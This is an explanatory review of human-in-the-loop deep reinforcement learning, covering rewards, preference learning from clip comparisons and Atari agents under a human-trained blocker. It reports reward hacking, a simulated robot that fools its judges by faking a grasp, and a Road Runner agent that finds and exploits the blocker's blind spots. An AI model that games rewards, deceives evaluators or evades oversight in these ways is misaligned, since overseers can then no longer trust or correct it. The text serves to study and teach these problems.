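# Human-in-the-loop deep reinforcement learning and human-AI collaboration: what it promises, and how safe and reliable it is

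## How a person takes part in deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's rule for acting is a neural network, which can turn raw camera images or joint angles into commands. The field became famous through programs that play Go, the video game Dota 2 and old Atari games. Human-in-the-loop deep reinforcement learning adds a person, who rates the agent, compares its attempts, demonstrates the task, blocks its actions or takes over the controls. A human signal is any information from a person that changes what the agent learns.

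In a loose sense, a person is always in the loop, because people pick the problem, define the states, actions and reward, and decide when an agent is fit for use. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) and *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024), both take this view. In the narrower sense, which is the one that matters for the methods, a person keeps influencing the agent while it learns or works.

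### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward and a new state. Often the agent gets only a partial observation, such as the picture from one camera. OpenAI's online primer *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes that the usual notation does not distinguish observations from states. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation is called the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers so that its actions earn more reward.

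The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, not just the next reward. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. In an example with γ = 0.99 from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route scores higher.

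The Q-function is a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given situation. An agent with an accurate Q-function can act well by picking the action with the highest value. To learn the estimate, Q-learning, a classic method, uses a simple consistency condition: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. After each step the method moves the old estimate a little towards that target:

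Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the state and the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size η sets how far the estimate moves.

Murphy works through an example with three states in a row, a reward of 1 at the far end, and γ = 0.9. The first attempt gives only the last move a value, 1. The second gives the move before it 0.9, and the third gives the opening move 0.81. In this plain form, the effect of the reward spreads back one step per attempt, which becomes very slow when there are hundreds of states.

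A table of values is enough for three states but not for camera images, so deep methods use a neural network as the Q-function. Robot arms take continuous commands, which means there are infinitely many possible actions and a program cannot check them all to find the best one. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks, an actor that is the policy and a critic that is typically the Q-function. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes how the critic's estimates guide the improvement of the actor.

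Past experience goes into a replay buffer, from which the learner draws its training examples, so it can use one experience many times. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine et al., 2020) describes the standard design, in which the buffer has a fixed size and new entries replace the oldest.

The Q-learning rule uses a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who or what chose the action. The choice may have come from an earlier version of the policy, another control program or a person with a joystick. Learning from actions that the current policy did not choose is called off-policy learning. It allows a person's actions to be stored in the buffer with the agent's own and used as training data.

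### Why bring in a person

Rewards are hard to specify. Taylor recalls a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that got stuck in a loop of rewards and never completed its task. Both policies scored well on the reward their designers had specified, a problem called reward hacking. To avoid this, a designer can reward only the finished task, but then the reward is zero almost everywhere, and an untrained agent may never find it.

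Learning also takes a great many trials. Retzlaff and colleagues report that the Go program AlphaGo trained for one month and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, trained for ten. Those agents practised in software, whereas a physical robot has to practise in real time, wears out its parts and needs somebody to put objects back in place.

Exploration can also do damage. An agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and the simplest method is to pick a random action now and then, say one time in ten. A robot arm that takes ten decisions a second would then receive about one random command every second. This is harmless in a video game, but when a robot's task involves touching a person, every sample involves physical contact. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) so treats the number of trials as an ethical constraint as well as an engineering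 one.

### Four points of entry

The most direct way for a person to take part is to give the agent rewards, for instance +1 for a good move and −1 for a bad one. The designer can add these to the environment's own reward. The person then has to supply less data, because the environment's reward also guides the agent's learning, as *CueLearner* (2025) notes.

Suppose a robot pushes a cup towards the middle of a table. The critic values this action at 0.5. The environment's reward is 0 because the task is not finished, but a person watching presses a button that gives a reward of +1. The discount factor is 0.9, the best action in the next state has a value of 0.4, and the step size is 0.1. The target is then 0 + 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36. This is 0.86 more than the old value, and the update adds a tenth of that difference, so the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.586.

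Without the button press, the target would have been 0.36 and the value would have fallen to 0.486. A mistaken −1 would have lowered it to 0.386, because the rule treats an accidental press the same as a careful judgment. The effect of the press also fades without further feedback. If the person leaves and the robot repeats the push under otherwise equal conditions, the next update lowers the value from 0.586 to about 0.563. This is a small example of dependence on the human signal, where the learner's performance or apparent safety relies on human help that will later be absent or wrong. A common remedy is to train another network to imitate the person, so that it can keep providing guidance in situations the person never saw.

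The quality of ratings depends on how they are collected. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality beside a humanoid robot and rate, with a thumbs up or thumbs down, whether it kept enough distance. One group was prompted for a rating after every third crate the robot delivered, while the other could give a rating at any time. The prompted group gave more ratings, about nine each compared with five, and 93 per cent of them were positive, compared with 78 per cent in the other group. But the unprompted ratings matched much more closely how safe people said they had felt. Prompted ratings may have been more positive because the prompt appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery. No robot was trained on these ratings, so the experiment does not show how they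 would affect an agent's learning.

A person can guide an agent by comparing two attempts and saying which is better, which many people find easier than scoring either one. The designer uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find a piece of behaviour, and the agent learns from its predictions. Comparing takes little skill. The human-robot interaction survey gives the example of rehabilitation patients, who may be unable to perform a movement but can still say which version they prefer. However, the reward model can make confident but wrong predictions about behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons.

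**Demonstration.** A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the whole task, given to the learner as an example. The designer can add it to the replay buffer before the agent's first attempt, or start by training the policy to copy it. Demonstrating a task can require expertise. In Taylor's example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson can still give ratings or preferences. Pure copying is fragile in tasks that involve contact, because a small error in position against a stiff surface becomes a large error in force. Some methods infer the demonstrator's goal instead of copying the movements, but they assume that the demonstrator acted optimally, which fatigue and reaction time prevent.

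**Intervention.** In an intervention, a person replaces the agent's action while the agent is running. The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which the person, not the policy, controls the system. A veto is a milder form in which the person only rules an action out. According to *BEE* (2026), a paper on robot learning, methods differ in when the person takes over and what the learner does with the resulting data. In DAgger, an early method, an expert who is always available supplies the right action for situations that the agent's own actions have led to. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in, while in ThriftyDAgger a risk budget governs the handover. Some learners then imitate the correction, some give it extra weight, and others treat the takeover itself as evidence of how good the agent's behaviour was. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes robot systems that add each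 correction to both a store of demonstrations and a store of the agent's running experience.

Corrections are valuable because they come from states where the agent tends to fail and rarely finds a good action on its own. But they are not always right. *OHP-RL* (2026) cites work on suboptimal interventions, and the BEE paper notes that a single correction can be reliable in one direction of movement and poor in another.

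### Training and operation

When a person takes over during training, the takeover changes what happens at that moment and also becomes training data. Once the agent is deployed, developers can let it go on learning, retrain it when the environment changes, or freeze its policy. If the policy is frozen, a takeover may prevent an accident, but the agent doesn't learn from it and is just as likely to repeat the mistake.

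The two kinds of help also need different tests. Help in training has worked if the policy performs well without the person. A trial with the person still at the controls measures the two together, which can make the policy look better than it is. Supervision in operation has worked if the supervisor notices trouble and acts in time, perhaps after hours without incident. Automation complacency, in which supervisors pay less attention as a system comes to seem reliable, makes this less likely. Retzlaff and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that a deployed agent relies too much on its human and loses its practical use. They want the agent to ask for help only when necessary.

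*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck" in training. The need for constant vigilance, together with fatigue, delay and cost, limits how long and on what scale a robot can train with a person present. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests that one person could watch several robots and step in where the risk or the learning value is greatest. It proposes judging this set-up by capability gained per human-hour, takeover frequency and safety incidents. Sharing one supervisor saves labour, but each robot then gets less of the attention its safety depends on.

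### Teacher, supervisor, teammate

Writers use "collaboration" for at least three different relationships between people and AI, and a good result in one may not hold in the others.

A teacher passes knowledge to the agent during training and takes no part afterward. The teacher can give ratings, comparisons, demonstrations or corrections. The natural measure of this approach is how well the policy performs alone, relative to the hours the teacher spent.

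A supervisor lets the agent do the work but can stop or correct it. The important measures are how much harm the supervisor prevents and how often they stop something harmless. Retzlaff and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about human roles, observe that designers tend to describe the person as a supervisor when they aim for reliability and as a collaborator when they aim for performance.

Human and robot teammates act on the same task at the same time. In one common formulation, the Q-function takes both the human's action and the robot's, because the value of each depends on the other. The proper test of the team is synergy, which means it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Teamwork also violates the learning rules' assumption that the environment behaves the same way over time, because the person and the robot adapt to each other.

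Eight cases cover this range: a simulated robot trained on people's comparisons of video clips, Atari agents with an overseer who could block actions, driving agents trained through human takeovers, robot arms corrected by hand, drones defending an airport with a human operator, agents trained to cook with a human partner, chat assistants trained on people's approval, and an automated car with a test driver as the last safeguard.

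### What the surveys claim

Advocates make four general claims for putting people in the loop, and the drone study has its own list of advantages.

The longest-standing claim for human involvement is that it speeds up learning. Taylor points to many examples in which human help improved learning significantly, and Retzlaff and colleagues expect it to reduce the data needed and ease the move from simulation to the real world. However, *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods need a great many interventions. On ten real-world manipulation tasks, its method raised success rates by 24.9 per cent and cut interventions by 9.3 per cent compared with other human-in-the-loop methods, not with robots learning alone. Comparing results across papers is harder still. The human-robot interaction survey criticises researchers for counting simulated episodes and human judgments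 in the same unit, which treats 10,000 simulated episodes as less data than 100 human comparisons, when the reverse is true for a rehabilitation patient.

A second claim is that human involvement makes training safer, because a person can stop the robot before it hits something and steer it away from states that lead to a collision. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but researchers have measured safety less than one might expect. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records on human feedback in human-robot collaboration and kept 20 studies, all of which had real participants and measured both the human and the robot. Ten of the 20 were pilots with fewer than 25 people. Of the 20, four examined safety-related robot actions such as collisions, one measured trust, and one measured how safe people felt.

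Another claimed benefit is behaviour closer to what people want, and the case for it is strongest where nobody can write down the reward. Retzlaff and colleagues offer ChatGPT as the leading example but also list its faults, including false statements and biases that human feedback itself can introduce. In robotics, Coroiu and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone does not produce a good policy; developers usually train first in simulation or on synthetic feedback and then refine the result with people. A robot's rising score on a reward model learned from its user is also hard to interpret, because the robot may have improved, or the robot and user may have adapted to each other.

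The most ambitious claim is that people and machines work better as a team. Retzlaff and colleagues present as a vision a partnership in which the human brings experience and knowledge of the field and the robot brings force, speed and precision. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people working with an adaptive AI partner succeeded more often, and were more satisfied, than people with a static assistant. These studies compare two kinds of assistant, so they leave open whether either team beat its stronger member working alone. The same review reports an experiment in which participants followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted their own correct judgment, so adding a machine can also make a person perform worse. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The human-robot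 interaction survey rates shared autonomy, where person and robot control a task jointly, as the furthest from deployment of the four approaches it compares, with most of the evidence coming from simulations and small groups of participants.

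## A simulated robot taught by comparing video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a reward for them. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips of the robot and picked the better clip in each pair. Developers later applied the same method to language models. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate an agent's actions directly, and their work showed that such ratings are hard to interpret.

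### Learning from direct ratings

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program uses these ratings to learn a function H(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it.

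Nine people trained Tetris agents with such ratings. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the rival programs in Knox and Stone's comparison had cleared five at most. The strongest rivals eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the human-trained agents reached, but they needed thousands of games to do so.

TAMER used a simple linear model, which could not handle raw images. A few months after the clip-comparison paper, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced that model with a deep neural network. To save the trainer's time, the researchers first trained part of the network to compress game images, which needs no human input. They also kept every rating in a replay buffer and reused it many times. Because people react late, the program applied each rating to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

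Nine trainers each spent 15 minutes teaching an agent the Atari game Bowling, giving roughly 1,000 ratings per session. All nine agents at least matched their trainers' own scores, and six beat them. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which suits this method well because the trainer can see within seconds whether a throw was good.

### Ratings that shift as the agent improves

Knox and Stone suspected that a trainer's ratings are a "moving target", because people expect more of an agent as it gets better. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and rated each step from −50 to 50, but the researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the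 green squares for one group, took a safe detour for another, and took the shortest safe path for a third. In the last round, it took the detour for all three groups.

People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among people who had seen the detour all along and −10.8 among those who had seen the best path. The action was the same each time, but people praised it if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise.

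TAMER treats a rating as a fixed property of the action, so it can fail when a trainer's ratings change as the agent learns. Suppose a trainer gives 4 points for a new skill and later only 1, because by then the skill is expected. TAMER lowers its predicted rating towards 1, and if it predicts 2 for another action, the agent switches to that action. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to train it to stay put when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for staying, a weaker signal than before, and it drove forward.

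Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats a rating as a judgment relative to the agent's current behaviour. The mathematical term for this is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of the action, and V(s) is the value the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +0.5. Once the agent has learned to pick the best, V is about 1 and the middle action's advantage is about −0.5. The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, much as trainers taper off their praise. In COACH, any positive rating, however small, makes an action more likely, and giving no rating leaves the policy unchanged.

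With COACH, the wheeled robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the result is weak evidence of how a novice would do. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour under three plausible kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

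### From ratings to comparisons

Cost was another obstacle. An Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody can rate all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore let a reward model supply the reward for everything the person never saw. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour.
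2. A person looks at two clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the pairs marked "can't tell".
3. The program fits the reward model to the answers.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the changed policy produces new clips.

The steps run at the same time, so the agent goes on practising while the person makes up their mind.

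The reward model gives a number to every time step, although the person judges only whole clips. To connect the two, the program adds up the predicted rewards within each clip and puts the sums, R₁ and R₂, into the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of pairwise choices from 1952:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they pick the second, it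 is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the correction to the reward model is almost three times as strong.

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent, so the reward model learns which behaviour is better but not whether any of it is good in absolute terms.

People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71 per cent. The adjustment matters most when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. With a reward gap of 10, it reduces the loss from a mistaken answer from about 10 to about 3.

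To decide which pairs to show, the team trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement was a rough measure of the models' uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

### What the agents learned

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the agent and measured afterwards how much of it the agent earned. They also removed other clues, for instance by blacking out the score on the Atari screen. Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task. The judges took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

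In eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pendulum, training on 700 human comparisons worked almost as well as training on the true reward. The team also tested a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task, except with a walking robot called Ant, where human answers were clearly better. The team had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk.

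Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat those trained on the score with a comparable algorithm. Agents exploring at random rarely overtake another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

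These comparisons rest on little data. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. On two of the robot tasks, one of the authors did the judging.

The backflip was a different kind of test because no reward for it existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant. They used comparisons to teach two other new behaviours: running on one leg, which took 800 comparisons, and keeping level with other cars in Enduro, which took about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and judged the results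 by watching.

The method saves human time but needs a lot of simulated time. Warnell and colleagues pointed out that it takes about 10 million simulated steps while the person is giving feedback, whereas Deep TAMER learned Bowling in a few thousand. This seriously limits its use on a physical robot with no good simulator.

### A false grasp and an endless rally

OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges saw a flat image, took this for a grasp and preferred those clips. The reward model learned their preference correctly, and the policy learned to produce behaviour that the reward model scored highly. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the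 scene so that people could judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the trick, but OpenAI gave no figures on how often such tricks occur or go unnoticed.

Another failure appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The clips showed only the agent's early behaviour, so as it improved, it was trained to maximise predicted reward in situations that the comparisons had not covered. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Human error cannot explain this, because a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in this experiment.

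So an agent with a reward model still depends on human answers. In their main experiments, the researchers kept asking questions throughout training, at a falling rate. On Atari, they also fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that recent behaviour counted for more. But regular questions would not have exposed the false grasp, because in that case the answers themselves were wrong.

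### Choosing what to ask

Each answer takes human time, so later researchers looked for ways to need fewer. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds expert demonstrations. The agent first imitates the expert, then improves on the imitation using a reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons. Other methods start with a reward model from similar tasks or with recorded experience. *UBP2* (2026) has no such head start and uses the program's uncertainty to guide its exploration.

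Asking a person to compare two clips is useless if the clips look the same to them, even if the question is informative in theory. The method in *DAPPER* (2025) therefore favours pairs that people can tell apart. To check this, *DAPPER* measured how often human participants could not distinguish two behaviours as the behaviours became more similar.

People may also overlook things when they teach. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from bystanders. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use an existing technique to detect which aspects of a task the demonstrations covered poorly. Their robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught aspects and discards its estimates for the neglected ones. It then shows the person two movements that differ mainly in a neglected aspect, such as the distance to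 the bystander, and tells them what to look at.

In simulation, discarding the misleading estimates improved the learned behaviour by 13 per cent on average after five questions, and by up to 30.8 per cent, compared with a standard way of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, the better starting estimates and the explanations each helped, and they helped most together. In that study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected aspects, so they did not test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

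The explanations also had a drawback. A person who looks only at the distance to the bystander doesn't show the robot how to weigh that distance against spilling the coffee. In simulations with one neglected aspect, the robot's performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named aspect over the others.

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) studied when a robot should ask for help. Their simulated arm asked only when its progress stalled or reversed. It learned to pick up a cube with 100 per cent success and about half as many requests as an arm that asked at every step. An arm without help reached 61 per cent. But an arm that asked at random moments also reached 100 per cent, with slightly fewer requests. The experiment therefore supports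 asking less often, but gives no evidence that the choice of moment mattered. The task was simple, as Muraleedharan and J H acknowledge, and a program played the part of the human.

### Telling the agent which way to change

A comparison shows which of two clips is better, but not what to change. Relative feedback, such as "more to the left", gives a direction. In *CueLearner*, a network learns from this feedback to predict how a person would correct an action. The program then uses these predictions to adjust the agent's actions during training, and the agent learns from the results.

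In a simulated billiards game, this method needed about a fifth as many labels as plain good-or-bad ratings to speed up learning by the same amount, and in a navigation task for a four-legged robot it needed just over a tenth as many. A program supplied the feedback in these tests, and the researchers did not test the method against clip comparisons. In a final test they gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, roughly five seconds each, which is about as long as Christiano's contractors took to compare two clips. The resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

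Feedback worked best when the robot needed only small corrections. When the researchers rotated its distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate in simulation fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 remarks raised it to 82. In a very different building, the robot needed much larger changes of direction. There, when the program allowed corrections of any size, feedback lowered the success rate from 68 to 61 per cent and raised collisions from 4 to 21 per cent.

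### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

All of these methods assume that somebody will notice when training goes wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this assumption with 280 participants. Each watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The program then searched a small set of ready-made policies and picked the one that best fitted the corrections. Participants had to choose between the old policy and the new one, and the researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

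Feedback often made the policy worse. In a control group that received every update automatically, the new policy was better in only 65 per cent of cases, averaged over 18 different boards. The figure was 74 per cent on the board where the participant had given the feedback, so that board alone overstated the benefit.

Some participants saw the old and new policies side by side on that same board. When an update had failed to improve the agent overall, they chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Others saw the two policies on the board where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Yet people who saw the familiar board rated the demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

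The better display requires a true score to find the board with the largest difference in score, and designers who rely on human feedback usually lack one. A program could instead look for boards where the two policies behave most differently, but Solomon and colleagues did not test whether that would help people as much.

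## Atari agents with an overseer who could block actions

Ratings and comparisons reach an agent only after it has acted, which is too late if the action does serious harm. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person check every action before it took effect, to test whether an agent could learn an Atari game without causing a catastrophe. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained to imitate the overseer took over. It stopped every catastrophe in two games but not in a third, and the researchers calculated that harder games would take months or years of human oversight.

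### From overseer to blocker

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even from an agent that has just started learning. For example, an overseer could accept a car driving slowly while it learns, but not hitting a pedestrian. The overseer judges each case as it comes up, so nobody has to define catastrophe in advance.

The scheme has five steps:

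1. The agent proposes an action, and the person sees it together with the current state before the game receives it.
2. If the action is acceptable, it goes through. If it is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the game's reward.
3. The program stores each state and proposed action, with a label showing whether the person blocked it.
4. The researchers use these records to train a blocker, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions about which actions to stop.
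5. Once the blocker does well on records held back from its training, the person leaves. The blocker goes on checking every action for good.

The blocker scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold the researchers choose. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions, but this only slows the agent's learning, which matters less than missing a catastrophe the blocker is meant to prevent.

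In the experiments, the blocker did not have to learn which safe action to substitute. When it blocked an action in Pong, it moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until it picked an action the blocker allowed.

### Results in three games

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophic. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

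Two of the paper's authors oversaw each new agent for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The agent then trained for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed with the blocker in place. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Under the scheme, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but this still missed the goal of learning without a single catastrophe.

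The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different designs, agents with a different learning algorithm, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all of these agents could still master the game. However, the rule in Pong depends only on the paddle's position, so it is an unusually easy safety rule to learn.

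### Why a penalty was not enough

To test whether a large penalty could teach agents to avoid catastrophes without continued blocking, the researchers trained comparison agents that a person blocked only at the start. After that, the agents could take catastrophic actions but received the penalty each time. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could get in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the algorithm reduced all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large.

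The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier because training on new experience changes its internal numbers. An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen no longer goes there, so its recent experience contains no penalties. Later updates can then undo what it learned, and the agent has to cause another catastrophe to learn it again.

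Chance was another possible explanation. The Pong agent draws its actions at random from a probability distribution, so even a well-trained agent will sometimes draw a bad action. To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how often an agent under the blocker attempted a catastrophe, with randomness and learning each switched on or off. The table shows attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose its actions | Learning on | Learning off |
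|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate of catastrophic actions was higher with the randomness removed but the agent still learning. Switching off learning alone cut the rate by three quarters, and also removing the randomness brought it to zero. This suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

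The blocker therefore has to stay in place. If an agent goes a whole day without a catastrophe, the blocker may be the reason, so the agent's record is little evidence of how it would behave alone. The agent still depends on the human signal, which is easy to overlook because the person has already left.

Recent work on shields, which are programs that rule out unsafe actions using a model of the environment, has found a similar pattern. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to cross a grid with lava reasonably well but broke the safety rule throughout training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that unshielded agents were generally less safe despite a strong penalty. Such results could have causes other than forgetting.

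In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, however, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car whose episode ended whenever it hit an obstacle or crossed a wall, so it earned no further reward. Its violations levelled off as training went on. So on some tasks an agent can learn to avoid harm by experiencing the consequences, but only after causing a good deal of it.

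### How the agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can benefit from letting the bird die at the right moment, because the game then repeats part of the first level, where the agent can earn more points than on the harder second level. Other researchers already knew of this loophole, and a perfect blocker would have prevented agents from using it.

An early version of the blocker seemed to work for 16 million frames. Then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker had presumably seen few images of the agent there and failed to recognise the danger.

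The agent could exploit the blocker's mistakes without knowing that a blocker existed. It tried many actions at random, and whenever the blocker missed a way of dying, the agent earned extra points and learned to repeat it. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A blocker that makes very few mistakes on recorded play can therefore fail badly later, because training leads the agent to the mistakes that earn points.

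The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker and found a few errors in their own labels. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and then retrained, the death rate fell twenty-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They found the errors only because the agent had died so often, which would have been too late if the deaths had been real catastrophes.

The choice of catastrophes also made the task easier. The overseer could prevent all three at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle up just before it entered the forbidden zone, and so needed no skill at the game. Many accidents can't be prevented so late. When a player loses a point in Pong, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would have had to foresee its consequences.

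Speed is another limit because the overseer needs time to look and react. The researchers could slow down an Atari game, but not a falling object or oncoming traffic. Even on a computer, slowing the task down may make learning impractically slow.

### The cost in human hours

To estimate how long a person has to watch, Saunders and colleagues use a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total human time, and t is the time a person needs for one observation. N is the number of catastrophic actions the blocker needs as examples. The ratio ρ is the number of observations the person looks at for each catastrophic one.

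In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and training the blocker required 120 catastrophic examples. The person therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, overseeing the agent.

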